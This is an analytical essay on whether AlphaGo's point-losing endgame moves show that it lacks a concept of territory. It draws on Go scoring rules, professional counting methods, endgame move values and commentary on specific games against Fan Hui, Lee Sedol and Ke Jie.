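# Does AlphaGo's Endgame Play Show That It Lacks a Concept of Territory?

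## The claim and the rules of Go it depends on

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, a board game for two players. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google, built it. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. No program had previously beaten a player of Lee's standing.

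People who followed the match noticed that when AlphaGo was ahead near the end of a game, it often played moves that even an amateur could see were worth less than others on the board. Strong human players rarely do this, because they follow a game largely by estimating how much territory each side has. Some observers concluded that AlphaGo was not judging positions by territory at all. Whether they were right to conclude this depends partly on Go's rules for deciding the winner.

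### Stones, territory and the score

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 intersections, called points. One player has black stones and the other has white. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing one stone on an empty point. Stones do not move afterwards. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four in the middle of the board and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. Another rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so a game cannot repeat endlessly.

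Some groups can never be captured. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. White can fill every liberty around the outside, but would then have to fill both eyes at once to capture the group, and a turn allows only one stone. A single white stone in either eye fails because it has no liberties and captures nothing. A group with two eyes, or a sure way of making them, is alive. A group with one eye is in danger, because White can fill the outside liberties and then play into the eye. Stones that cannot avoid capture are called dead, even while they are still on the board.

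Territory consists of the empty points that one player has surrounded and the opponent cannot successfully invade. Counting it therefore requires judging life and death as well as looking at outlines. White can always put a stone inside Black's area, and the area is Black's territory only if that stone can neither live there nor connect to safety. DeepMind (2017) called Go a game of territory, but added that the decisive battles depend on the balance of power between groups.

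Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, suggest that players may at first have tried to finish with more stones on the board than the opponent, rather than to surround space. Enclosing an area serves that aim because the player who encloses it can fill it later and the opponent cannot. On this view, territory is a kind of forecast of where each side's stones could end up. A program that could predict which player would hold each point at the end would have much of the concept of territory, however it made the prediction.

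AlphaGo's games used area scoring, the method of the Chinese rules. Each player scores one point for each of their living stones on the board and one for each empty point those stones surround, and dead stones count for the opponent. White also receives komi, 7.5 points in AlphaGo's games, to make up for Black's advantage of moving first. The half point prevents ties in practice. The margin is the difference between the two scores after komi.

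When every point on the board belongs to one side or the other, the two areas add up to 361, and Black needs at least 185 points to win. With 185 against White's 176, Black leads by 9 on the board and wins by 1.5 after komi. With 184 against 177, Black leads by 7 and loses by half a point. If Black is heading for 190 points, a winning margin of 11.5, Black can let White have five of those points and still win, but would lose by giving up a sixth.

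By the endgame, both players know roughly which groups live and who owns which part of the board, but they still have to settle the exact borders. A move may push a border back by several points or by only one, and players usually take the largest such move first. Variations also get shorter as the board fills up, until a good player can read the position out to the final score. A slack move, one that gives up points compared with the best available move, is therefore much easier to identify in the endgame than earlier.

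Under area scoring, adding a stone inside one's own territory doesn't by itself change the score, because surrounded empty points and occupied points both count. It does use up a turn, which matters if a move worth points remains elsewhere. Japanese rules count surrounded empty points and captured stones but not the stones on the board, so the same move normally loses a point. A spectator who learned to count the Japanese way can therefore mistake such a move for a loss under area scoring.

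Finally, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Kirby, a poster in the March 2016 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, compared it to a bet in which the winner gains one dollar and the loser loses one, regardless of the margin. Players often do not establish the margin. All five games between AlphaGo and Lee ended by resignation, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so any figure for the points AlphaGo gave away in them is an analyst's estimate.

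### The inference

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Strong human players do not give up points for nothing.
2. They avoid it because they use the territory heuristic: they judge who is ahead by estimating each side's points, and they judge a move by the points it gains.
3. AlphaGo, when it was ahead late in a game, often gave up points for no visible gain.
4. Therefore AlphaGo does not evaluate positions by territory.

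The stronger conclusion that AlphaGo has no concept of territory needs further argument, because a player might have the concept without using it to evaluate positions.

The first premise is sound only because it includes the words "for nothing". Professionals who are ahead deliberately give up points to remove a danger or simplify the game. Bill Spight, an amateur player known for his work on the mathematics of endgames, granted this in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, but wrote that many of the moves such programs play when ahead look silly rather than safe.

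The second premise fits the way people describe their own games. O'Reilly's *Learning from AlphaGo* presents human play as a series of projects, such as reducing the opponent's territory in one corner or building one's own in another. Players therefore consider territory when they plan their moves as well as when they count the final score.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, because a gain that is not visible may still exist. During the match, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that if a person thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, the person should conclude that they have misjudged one of the two. This seems roughly right as a default for the opening and the middle of the game. It is much weaker for the last stage, where a competent player can read every line to the end and check that giving up points gained nothing.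 Yudkowsky also retreated somewhat after AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and accepted that some of its stupid-looking moves really were stupid.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises, even if all of them are true. It also requires that any player who evaluated by territory would avoid slack moves, as people do. Evidence from human players gives only limited support for this. People who count territory also tend to want more of it, partly because a bigger lead protects them against their own later mistakes. Watching them therefore cannot show whether a program that counts territory must also try to gain more of it.

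### Who has argued something like it

The simplest inference from slack play is that the program is weak at the endgame. In a July 2016 forum thread, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), a player called macelee looked at games by Zen, another Go program, and judged its endgame very weak. macelee thought Zen would have no chance against players of about macelee's own level unless it had a large lead by the end of the middle game. Another poster replied that programs of this type tend to give up points when they are ahead, and that AlphaGo had done the same with points it did not need.

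Two days after the Lee match ended, Spight wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016) that AlphaGo has its own heuristics for winning the game at hand, and that these are "obviously different from the human developed heuristics of the endgame". Spight's example was evaluating the size of plays, which means working out how many points each move is worth and usually taking the largest. Spight considered it an advantage of human heuristics that they apply to endgames in general and not only to the game in progress. This claim is close to the fourth step of the inference, at least for the choice of moves, but it does not concern whether AlphaGo has an internal estimate of who owns which parts of the board.

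In 2021 an amateur player took the argument further in an online debate about whether a person could ever know everything that the best Go program knows. The player argued that good players memorise endgame patterns, each of which gives the local move that gains the most points. If AlphaGo had such patterns, it could use them to choose the larger of two moves that it rated as practically certain to win. AlphaGo often played the smaller one, so the player concluded that it was not relying on knowledge of the best local move and was playing more by the whole board than people do.

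A fair objection raised in the same debate is that the size of the lead may be part of the pattern. A program could have learned one response to a local shape when the game is close and another when the game is already won. The answer in the 2021 argument was that people also know when they are far ahead and still do not throw points away. But this does not show that a program with local knowledge must behave the same way. The claim is also plausible only if it stays narrow. AlphaGo's neural networks begin by processing small neighbourhoods of the board, so they use local patterns of some kind. The dispute is about whether they use patterns that identify the move worth the most points.

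The same player said that a chess program with a clearly won endgame finishes it in a straightforward way, much as a professional would. To play like AlphaGo, it would have to sacrifice pieces whenever doing so did not affect the result, make aimless moves for a while, and deliver checkmate only when a limit on the number of moves forced it to. The player argued that people can therefore learn endgames far more easily from a chess program than from AlphaGo.

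The contrast is useful, but part of it comes from the rules of the two games, not from what the programs understand. A chess player who is ahead must still make progress towards checkmate, or the game ends in a draw. In Go, the board fills up, both players pass, and the one with the larger area wins, even if the last thirty moves were careless. The same effect can occur in chess. A table of chess endgames that recorded only which positions are won would rate the quickest mate and a long detour equally, as long as both kept the win.

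Another version of the claim was about how players group stones. During the Lee match, Splinter's *Here's what's exciting about Google's AI beating a human Go champion* reproduced a post by a commenter called fhe, who recalled learning to treat connected stones as a single unit, like an army, that could be alive or dead, strong or weak. After watching AlphaGo, fhe suspected that it might not group stones this way, or might have its own way of grouping them. Territory depends on the life and death of groups, so this would matter if true. But fhe offered it as an impression, based on strange moves in general rather than on endgames.

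Yudkowsky pointed out that gaining territory was not explicitly part of what AlphaGo was built to maximise, and that its moves sometimes failed to track territory or a lead on points. Some Go players had explained AlphaGo's slack moves by supposing that it prefers a 90% chance of winning by one point to an 80% chance of winning by ten. Alex Irpan (2016) objected that even this credits the program with too much: "AlphaGo DOES NOT EVEN KNOW THE POINT MARGIN EXISTS." Irpan wrote that it distinguishes only wins, losses and draws.

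That is the closest any of these writers comes to denying that AlphaGo has a concept of territory, but Irpan is writing about the margin. A program whose only results are wins and losses can still form some estimate of which side owns which points as it predicts those results, because under area scoring those points decide who wins. Spight and the 2021 argument deal with how AlphaGo picks its endgame moves, and Yudkowsky with what it aims at. The claim that AlphaGo lacks a concept of territory is stronger than anything they wrote.

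People have also inferred missing concepts from play in other cases. *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* treats brittle play by KataGo, a later Go program, as evidence about whether it had properly learned the concept of liberties. That argument is stronger because it starts from errors that lose games, rather than from moves that did AlphaGo no harm.

### Three readings of the conclusion

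"AlphaGo does not evaluate by territory" can mean at least three different things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim can mean that nothing in AlphaGo's networks or search represents which player owns which part of the board. This is the reading closest to "no concept". If it were right, we would expect AlphaGo to make mistakes in close games where the result depends on an accurate count, and we would expect to find no estimate of ownership in its networks. There is some reason to doubt this reading. A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a small Go network that developed something a player would recognise as predicted territory, although it was trained only to predict the next move in human games.

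The claim can also mean that AlphaGo represents territory but does not use it to choose moves. Neural networks can carry information that has little or no effect on their output, so finding an estimate of ownership inside the network would not count against this reading. To test this reading, a researcher would have to alter the estimate and see whether the program's moves or its evaluation of the position changed.

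AlphaGo may instead use territory but not value extra points. A student who needs 50 marks to pass an exam may know what each question is worth, answer enough to be safe, and leave the rest blank. The blank answers do not show that the student cannot add up marks. If AlphaGo is like this student, its slack moves, which give up points, should be common when its lead is large and disappear when a single point would change the winner.

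A slack move in a game that is already won fits all three readings about equally well. Only moves from close games, where one point could matter, could distinguish the readings.

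## How human players judge positions by territory

The inference that AlphaGo lacks a concept of territory compares its play with the territory heuristic, so it depends on what that heuristic involves and how closely strong players follow it. One of the fullest descriptions is in a book by Lee Changho, the South Korean professional who dominated Go before Lee Sedol. Fairbairn (2013) summarised the book for English readers in *Yi Ch’ang-ho on Evaluating Positions*, which uses another spelling of Lee Changho's name. Professionals often work with a ghost writer, but Fairbairn thought the amount of specific detail suggested that Lee Changho had contributed a fair amount himself.

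### Counting a position

The player first decides where the borders will run. Before the endgame the walls still have gaps, so the player draws an imaginary line between friendly stones that are up to two spaces apart, and from the outermost stones down to the edge of the board. The empty points behind the line count as prospective territory. The player draws the line there because the opponent can usually force the border back about that far.

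The player then subtracts points that the opponent can still take away. In one example, an area that would be worth 10 points on an open board is worth only 8 because White has strong stones beside it. If an area's value depends on who plays there first, the player averages the two possible values. One position on the side is worth 17 points to Black if Black reinforces it and 11 if White invades, so Black counts 14.

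This averaging applies to gote moves, which do not force a reply. A sente move forces one, so its player keeps the initiative and can expect to be able to play it. Spight wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* that players who cannot read the game out follow the same convention, assuming that each side will get a small gote play half the time and that the owner of a small sente play will almost always get it.

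In Fairbairn's main example, a player counts the whole board. The player first imagines White making all the forcing moves that White can expect to get, which leaves Black with areas of 25 and 37 points, or 62 in total. The player then does the same with Black's forcing moves, which leaves White with areas of 10, 4, 12 and 42 points, or 68. It is Black's turn, but White leads by 6 points before komi and by more after it. Trimming the border of White's largest area would not gain enough, so Black must invade it.

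According to the book, a player short of time can quickly guess the size of each area. In the same position, this gives Black 55 points and White 56. Both counts put White ahead, but they differ by 12 points on the size of White's largest area. In an even cruder method, the player skips the totals, cancels Black's areas against White's areas of similar size, and looks at what remains, which here is White's small top right corner and komi.

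None of these methods relies on territory alone. Lee Changho's book adds an unspecified extra amount for stones that have room to expand. It compares secure points to cash and this potential to a promissory note that might bounce. It also limits counting to stable positions. In one example, Black seems to have 19 points to White's 4, but both sides have weaknesses, and Black can count 25 by moving first.

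### How much professionals count

Fairbairn doubts that most professionals count much before the late stages of a game. In the 2016 forum thread *Debunking Michael Redmond's Positional Judgement*, he listed several recent Japanese books on evaluation that contain hardly any counts. The books identify weak groups and badly placed stones and use them to infer who is behind.

Fairbairn also argued that the purpose of an evaluation is to find the next move. Players should play safely when ahead and take risks when behind. If they are unsure, they can count, but will often still be unsure afterwards. On this account, whether the lead is 10 points or 15 makes no practical difference. Fairbairn concluded that "you are assessing moves based on winrate, just like AlphaGo".

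Another poster in the thread, pwaldron, told a story that supports this. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, called one player's lead comfortable while commenting on a game. pwaldron asked how many points of komi it would take for him to want to change sides. Redmond studied the board for much longer before giving a number. pwaldron concluded that Redmond had based his first judgement on something other than points.

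But Charles Matthews pointed out in reply that a person can see that one sum is larger than another by comparing the parts, without adding up either. So Redmond may have been comparing territories without totalling them, as in the crudest of Lee Changho's three methods.

Lee Changho's book recommends heavier counting, with a detailed count at least three times in a game. In Baduk Monthly's *Excerpts from an interview with Lee Changho* (2000), he said he discarded most candidate moves after reading 20 to 30 moves ahead, then read about 100 moves ahead for the one or two that were left. He found the reading easier than deciding which of the final candidates gave the better result. He also admitted that he got nervous when he was behind in territory.

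All of this is testimony from players and teachers, who can be wrong about how they think. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe that players find their Go knowledge hard to put into words and often explain a move by saying that it felt right. Players' judgements are also not always good. In *How is your positional judgement?*, Spight asked other players to judge a position only 31 moves into a game, where a strong program, Elf, gave one side an 89.5% chance of winning. Spight started the thread because such programs had exposed weaknesses in the old ways of judging positions.

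The inference's second premise, that strong players judge by estimating points, therefore seems exaggerated for the opening and the middle game. It is much more plausible for the endgame, where the complaints about AlphaGo arose. Even Fairbairn accepts that professionals count in the endgame, because by then the differences in strength and efficiency between groups are too hard to see.

### The price of an endgame move

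Once the borders are nearly fixed, counting territory is easy by Lee Changho's standards. Deciding which border to settle first is harder, and players do it by estimating how many points each move is worth.

Players work out the value of a move from the swing, which is the difference in the final margin between Black playing first in an area and White playing first there. Under area scoring, each point on the board that changes hands shifts the margin by 2, because one side loses it and the other gains it. If three points depend on who moves first, the swing is 6.

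A player who counts every open gote play at its average gets what we call the midpoint count. Making one of those plays gains half its swing compared with that count, so a gote play with a swing of 6 gains 3 points for whoever makes it.

The value of a move depends partly on whether it is sente, meaning that the opponent has to answer it. Suppose Black has a sente play that decides two points of the board, a swing of 4. Black can make it without losing a turn, so the midpoint count already includes the result, and Black gains nothing on the count by playing it. If White plays there first, however, White gains the full 4 points with a single move. Players call this a reverse sente, and it is worth as much to White as a gote play with a swing of 8.

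The first part of *Go endgame values with area counting* (2025), a series of posts by an amateur player, points out that teaching material usually gives these values for Japanese scoring. The series converts between Japanese and area scoring by subtracting an allowance for the extra stones played from the swing under area scoring, so that players get no credit just for placing stones. The allowance is 2 for a gote play and 1 for a sente play. In the second part, a sente play with two points at stake comes to 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the comparable gote play, with four points at stake, comes to 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, which is still twice as much. The allowance is the same for every gote play, so it never changes their order.

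The next example is a position with only three open plays. All are gote, none affects the others, and their swings under area scoring are 6, 4 and 2 points. After the first move, both players take the largest play left. The table shows the results for the player to move when the midpoint count after komi starts at −1.5 or +5.5.

| First move | Gain on the midpoint count | Starting from −1.5 | Starting from +5.5 |
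|---|---|---|---|
| The largest play | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | Wins by 0.5 | Wins by 7.5 |
| The smallest play | 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 | Loses by 1.5 | Wins by 5.5 |
| A stone inside the player's own territory | −3 + 2 − 1 = −2 | Loses by 3.5 | Wins by 3.5 |

A player starting from −1.5 wins only by making the largest play, while a player starting from +5.5 wins even after wasting a turn. In both positions, starting with the smallest play loses 2 points and wasting the turn loses 4. These mistakes change the winner only from −1.5, where the game is close.

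A player who knew how many points each play was worth, and who cared only about winning, could therefore waste a turn from +5.5 without any error of judgement. But if the player wasted every turn, the opponent would take all three plays, and +5.5 would become −0.5. To give up points safely, a player needs some way to tell how many can be spared.

Taking the largest play first is always right when the plays are as simple and separate as these. Real endgames are more complicated because a move can create a further threat. In American Go E-Journal's *Michael Redmond on Studying, Improving Your Game and How the Pros Train* (2010), Redmond described calculating the values of moves to a sixth or a twelfth of a point and still finding them inexact. Two moves of about the same size can lead to different endgames, and a player who relies on the calculation can easily lose a couple of points. To avoid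 this, Redmond read the endgame out. He could do this for the last 30 moves, and he said top players could do it for the last 100 in under an hour.

The point values that players assign to endgame moves are a shortcut, even for a player who wants as many points as possible. A move that looks a point too small by these values may be correct, so an analyst has to read the position to the end before confidently calling it slack.

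### The heuristic written as a program

Before programs learned to evaluate positions from data, programmers wrote the territory heuristic by hand. Müller's *Counting the Score* describes how this worked in Explorer, a Go program he developed. Explorer used area scoring by default, and its method is close to the one in Lee Changho's book.

Explorer first searched for groups that could be captured and marked which groups were alive, weak or dead. It then evaluated territory in four steps.

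1. It matched patterns to find "dividers", which are barriers between two stones of one colour or between a stone and the edge. It ignored any that belonged to dead groups.
2. It used the stones and dividers to cut the board into zones for each player, and classed each zone as safe territory, potential territory, threatened or unused. A large area with a loose boundary might count only as potential territory.
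3. It measured how far each point was from the nearest black stone and the nearest white stone, up to a distance of five, without crossing enemy stones or dividers.
4. It used those distances to class the remaining points as near to one player, on the boundary between the two, or far from both.

The program then gave each point a weight. A point of safe territory counted +1 for Black or −1 for White. Potential territory and nearby points had weights in between, and points on the boundary or far from both players counted zero. With *w(p)* for the weight of point *p*, the estimated margin for Black was

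Σ *w(p)* − komi,

where the sum runs over the parts of the board that Explorer judged in this way. For some local positions, such as certain endgames, it could calculate an exact average value and add that instead.

Explorer therefore had a concept of territory in a very direct sense, since anyone could open the program and find the list of points it assigned to each side. But Müller found that a program that played by territory alone was greedy and spread its stones too thinly. Many good moves repair a weakness but add nothing to the estimated score, or even seem to lower it. Programmers often dealt with this by giving a bonus to the types of move that the evaluation misjudged.

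Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a more general problem with hand-written knowledge. The developers of GNU Go, another program of this kind, added a pattern whenever they found a tactical mistake. As the patterns accumulated, they interacted in ways nobody had predicted and could make the program weaker.

Müller also saw that even a perfect estimate of the score would not be enough. He gave two positions in which Black can either attack a white group or defend and let it live. Black should defend in the position where Black is winning, but in the other Black is behind and attacking is the only chance.

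An invented example shows why a program that maximises its expected score cannot choose correctly both when it is ahead and when it is behind. Suppose the attack has an even chance of success and, compared with defending, gains 30 points if it works and loses 20 if it fails. The average gain is 5 points whatever the current score, so the program always attacks. That is the wrong choice if defending would win by 5.5 points, because attacking turns a certain win into an even gamble. It is the right choice if defending would lose by 5.5, since the program then has an even chance of winning a game it would otherwise lose.

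Müller concluded that a program should estimate its chance of winning, and believed that several programs already did something similar. People who wrote territory into their programs by hand thus also aimed to choose moves by the chance of winning, so choosing moves this way was not a sign that a program lacked the concept of territory.

### Why points stand in for winning

Mike Novack, another poster in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, argued that people count points, even if only winning matters, because they cannot calculate the probability of winning. They can calculate the lead on points, and Novack argued that the move with the best chance of winning usually also keeps or increases that lead.

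Spight replied that people do think about their chances, but not very well. They know that two players of equal strength have even chances, and that a player one rank stronger might win two games in three. But 30 moves into an even game, they would struggle to estimate Black's chance of winning. Spight suspected that strong players could learn to do better by regularly placing small bets on professional games in progress.

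Spight also preferred points because he wanted to limit the largest error he could make in an evaluation, and found it easier to put bounds on an error in points than on an error in a probability. He thought that points become a better guide to the chances of winning as the game nears its end.

Novack and Spight disagree less than they appear to. Novack's argument requires only that points work better than probabilities for people, and Spight agrees, at least for the endgame. Novack's stronger claim, that people cannot estimate probabilities at all, is hard to reconcile with how players decide when to take risks.

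A simple model shows when points are a good substitute. Suppose a player estimates a lead of *m* points, and the final margin differs from this estimate by a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance of winning is then Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

In the middle game *s* might be 10, and increasing the lead from 5 points to 7 then raises the chance of winning from 69% to 76%. Late in the game *s* might be 2, and the same two points raise the chance only from 99.4% to 99.98%. When a player can read everything to the end, *s* is zero and the two points don't change the chance of winning.

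Points track winning closely only while the result is in doubt, but people mostly keep collecting them after it is settled. One sensible reason, as Spight pointed out in an earlier post in the thread, is that a player who lets the lead shrink may later make an error larger than what is left of it. The habit also saves effort, because the player doesn't have to work out at every turn how many points are safe to give away.

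### Giving up points for safety

The same model explains why a player might give up points on purpose. Suppose a player leads by 7 points in an unsettled position, with *s* at 10 and a 76% chance of winning. A solid move would give up 3 points but settle most of the board, reducing *s* to 3. The lead would fall to 4 points, but the chance of winning would rise to 91%. A strong player would gladly make this move, even though it is a mistake by the territory heuristic.

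Professionals do play this way, as Spight granted. Dave Sigaty, a strong amateur in Tokyo, wrote in the same thread that it is not unusual. *Relentless* (An, Hoak and Ormerod, 2016), a commentary on the games between Lee Sedol and the Chinese professional Gu Li, lists "Simplify the game when ahead" and "Winners can be generous" among its principles. Another is "Playing too safely is risky", because a player can give up too much.

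Spight mentioned a mathematical version of the idea, which Elwyn Berlekamp had proposed more than 20 years earlier. The player answers any opposing move that creates a bigger threat than anything else on the board. If the player makes no mistakes, this limits the opponent's gain to the size of the largest play already available, except in certain repeated captures. Spight disliked letting an opponent dictate his moves, but thought the strategy worth considering for a player who was far enough ahead.

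Lee Changho is the best-known example of a player who preferred a secure win to a large one. Go Magic's *Lee Changho*, which draws on a memoir by his teacher and later rival Cho Hunhyun, says that Cho and many others were tempted to take risks for a crushing win, while Lee Changho looked for the most secure route, even if it won by only half a point. Ryu's *Lee Changho's Half-Point Games as the "Divine Calculator"* similarly says that he played even more solidly once he judged that he was certain to win. His opponents took heart when they saw him yield again and again, but they still lost.

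The numbers partly fit this reputation. Go Magic's *Learning From Pro Autobiographies, Part 2* reports that in games between Lee Changho and Cho, Lee Changho won by half a point 20 times and Cho 5 times. Asia Economy reports that 10 of Lee Changho's 73 wins in 1995 were by half a point, while none of Lee Sedol's 75 wins in 2010 were.

But 10 wins in 73 is about 14%, so Go Magic's statement that Lee Changho aimed to win by half a point every time can't be taken literally. A half-point win also doesn't show that the winner gave up points. He may have won a close game by playing the endgame more accurately, or come back from a losing position. Descriptions of how Lee played when ahead are stronger evidence, but they come from a rival and from journalists, not from a count of the points he conceded.

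Lee Changho was famous for counting territory accurately, and that accuracy made it safe for him to give up points when he was ahead. Slack moves by a leading player are therefore not enough to conclude that the player ignores territory.

Lee Changho gave up points for security. To use the first premise of the inference against AlphaGo, an analyst has to show that a particular move gave up points without removing any danger or simplifying the position.

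## What AlphaGo's endgame moves looked like

Few complaints about AlphaGo's endgame come with that kind of demonstration. Most consist of a move or short sequence, sometimes a rough estimate of the points lost, and a commentator's impression that something was wrong.

### Games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The earliest case is game 1 against Fan Hui, on 5 October 2015, the only one of the five published games that reached a count. The game record in *AlphaGo*, an online archive of its games, shows AlphaGo winning by 2.5 points as White. Manning, who refereed the match, gave the margin as 1.5 in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, but warned that he had not written down all the details. The game record is more likely to be right. Under area scoring with a komi of 7.5, White normally wins by 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on, not by 1.5.

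An amateur player later analyzed this endgame from move 146. The analyst first counted 48 points for Black and 52.5 for White, using a komi of 6.5 instead of 7.5. Of the most valuable plays that followed, AlphaGo got one gote play and its follow-up. Fan Hui got the other large gote play and, in the analyst's view, all the sente plays that mattered. With nine small plays left, AlphaGo made one that the analyst valued at 2 points instead of one valued at 2.5, which Fan Hui soon took. The analyst concluded, with some surprise, that Fan Hui had played a much better endgame than AlphaGo.

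The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. With the right komi, White led by 5.5 points at move 146, so the lead shrank by 3 points before the end. But it was Fan Hui's turn, and the count didn't include the value of moving first, which was 2 points in the earlier example with three open plays. Much or perhaps all of the drop could have happened with correct play on both sides.

If the analyst was right, though, this case matters more than most, because the game was close. AlphaGo could have lost one more point of the board and still won by half a point, but if it had lost two, it would have lost the game. This was also the weakest version of AlphaGo to face a professional. Okun, who reported from AlphaGo's 2017 matches in Wuzhen, China, wrote that DeepMind had found that the version that beat Lee Sedol was strong enough to give this one a three-stone head start.

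In game 2 against Lee, AlphaGo played Black. A player called Temp wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* that it lost about 5 points in the upper right by choosing to capture some stones in the centre. Two sets of three stones more or less surrounded each other there, and Temp suspected that AlphaGo miscalculated such races, in which each side tries to capture the other first. Temp did not think AlphaGo gave up the points because it was ahead. Miscalculating these races would be a more serious fault than indifference to points it didn't need to win, since territory depends on which stones live.

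The Go programmer Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, described what was probably the same exchange and saw nothing wrong with it. When Lee threatened the territory at the top with move 166, AlphaGo secured points in the centre instead. Kierulf commented of the points that "it doesn't matter where on the board they are". On this reading AlphaGo made a trade, and its net loss is what it gave up minus what it gained. Temp gave no count, so it is unclear whether the 5 points allow for the gain. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

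Temp's other examples included a sequence in the bottom right of game 5. Fan Hui, who wrote DeepMind's commentary on the match, looked at AlphaGo's data for what seems to be the same sequence, in which a group of its stones died. He reported in *Game 5* that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He thought the choice was foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. But he also noted that the dead stones later made a very large move possible elsewhere, so even here it is unclear how much, if anything, AlphaGo lost overall.

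Spight gave the most exact valuation of any of these moves. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, he calculated that AlphaGo's reverse sente play at move 264 of the same game was worth 1 point, when another was worth 1.25. A final score can't change by a quarter of a point, so choosing the smaller play loses nothing in some positions and at least a point in others. Spight thought AlphaGo might have lost nothing here. He called the move a misstep rather than a mistake, and said it was not one of the silly-looking moves that people complained about, but that the same choice could lose in another game. Lee resigned 16 moves later. By Fan's account, he had been a few points behind since about move 180.

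### The narrow wins of 2017

Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo won 60 fast online games, most of them against leading professionals. Commentators call this version Master, after one of the names it used. In American Go E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), Redmond praised its ability to simplify complicated positions but complained of its "disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and winning by as little as possible.

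Redmond is a far stronger player than the amateurs who had made similar complaints, and he had studied these games closely. He was describing a general habit, though, and attached no figure to a particular move. The results only partly fit the description. Fourteen of the 60 games reached a count, with these margins in *AlphaGo*:

| AlphaGo's winning margin | Games |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
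| 2.5 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 1 |

Six of the fourteen wins were by 4.5 points or more, so Master did not always let its lead shrink to the minimum, though it may have led by more earlier in those games. The narrow wins are not strong evidence of slack play. Professionals usually resign when they are far behind, so games that reach a count tend to be close whether or not the winner has given up points.

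The best-known narrow win came on 23 May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (Garlock, 2017) reports that Redmond judged AlphaGo to be ahead from fairly early in the game. Okun wrote that AlphaGo had "let" Ke Jie get so close, and that professionals had noticed its tendency to play slowly when ahead. None of these reports identifies a move that gave up points, or gives an agreed figure for AlphaGo's lead before it shrank.

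At the press conference, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and takes the path with less risk. VentureBeat's *Google’s AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) attributed the narrow margin to this. That explains safe moves like Lee Changho's, but not moves that gave up points without making the win safer.

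A better example comes from a game three days later, in which five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two. According to the note in *AlphaGo*, AlphaGo's answer gave them much more. AlphaGo was so far ahead that this made no difference, and the team resigned after 254 moves. The note doesn't give AlphaGo's move or the number of points it lost, so an analyst would still have to check whether the move was also the safest one.

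In *SAI*, a paper about a Go program that aims for a high score, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) stated that AlphaGo is known to play suboptimal moves in the endgame. They cited moves 210 and 214 of a game in *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's book of AlphaGo's games, and "many games" in the book that did not end by resignation. They did not say how many points either move lost. The citation shows that the behaviour was familiar enough for researchers to treat it as a problem worth solving.

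DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. According to a later forum comment, Redmond often found in his video reviews that the winning side led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves to go, then played carelessly and won by only half a point, never giving away enough to lose. The commenter found this strange because the careless moves did not seem to make the win more certain.

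Redmond's own remarks fit the comment. Introducing game 44 in American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020), he described two big groups that might have died, followed by "a half point difference of course". According to American Go E-Journal, though, he called the endgame in game 5 of the series "beautiful", so he did not find every endgame careless.

All 50 games officially ended by resignation, so any half-point margin in the forum comment comes from someone counting the position. Under area scoring, a White lead of 1.5 points can't normally shrink to 0.5, because the smallest possible loss takes White from 2.5 to 0.5. Redmond may have been counting by Japanese rules, where margins can change by one point. By either count, the winner gave away very little in these games, much less than one would expect from the team game. A half-point result is unsurprising when both players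 are the same program.

### How reliable the cases are

People selected these moves because they looked odd and left out the hundreds of endgame moves that looked normal, so we can't tell from them how often AlphaGo gave up points. The moves also come from several versions of the program over almost two years. If the version that played Fan Hui had a weakness, Master may not have had it. Redmond said that AlphaGo had "changed dramatically" between the Master games and the self-play games.

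Excluding one game in which AlphaGo partnered a human on each side, the archive lists 74 games that it played against people. Only 16 of them ended with the score being counted, so it is hard to check how many points AlphaGo's endgame moves lost.

A final score would not show how many points a single move gained or lost, because it combines the effects of all the moves on both sides. Most of the commentators did not publish the analysis of possible continuations needed to calculate this.

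Even very strong players can take a long time to judge a move correctly. *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* covers another self-play game, from early 2016, which Fan Hui analysed with two professional world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. White's move 136 at first appears to give away points. After several hours, the three concluded that without it Black could answer a later push better and end up with more points. Then Zhou found a flaw in that explanation, and they had to start again. They eventually concluded that White still did well even if three of its stones died.

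The same commentary describes one of the few apparent losses of territory in a close game. White's move 126 lost territory for no reason that Fan could see, and he said it "must be called a mistake". AlphaGo gave Black a 53% chance of winning at that point, so White had no lead to protect. But the move came well before the endgame, and the three analysts needed hours to understand a move played ten moves later. One such mistake would not show that AlphaGo lacked a concept of territory, since professionals also misjudge it.

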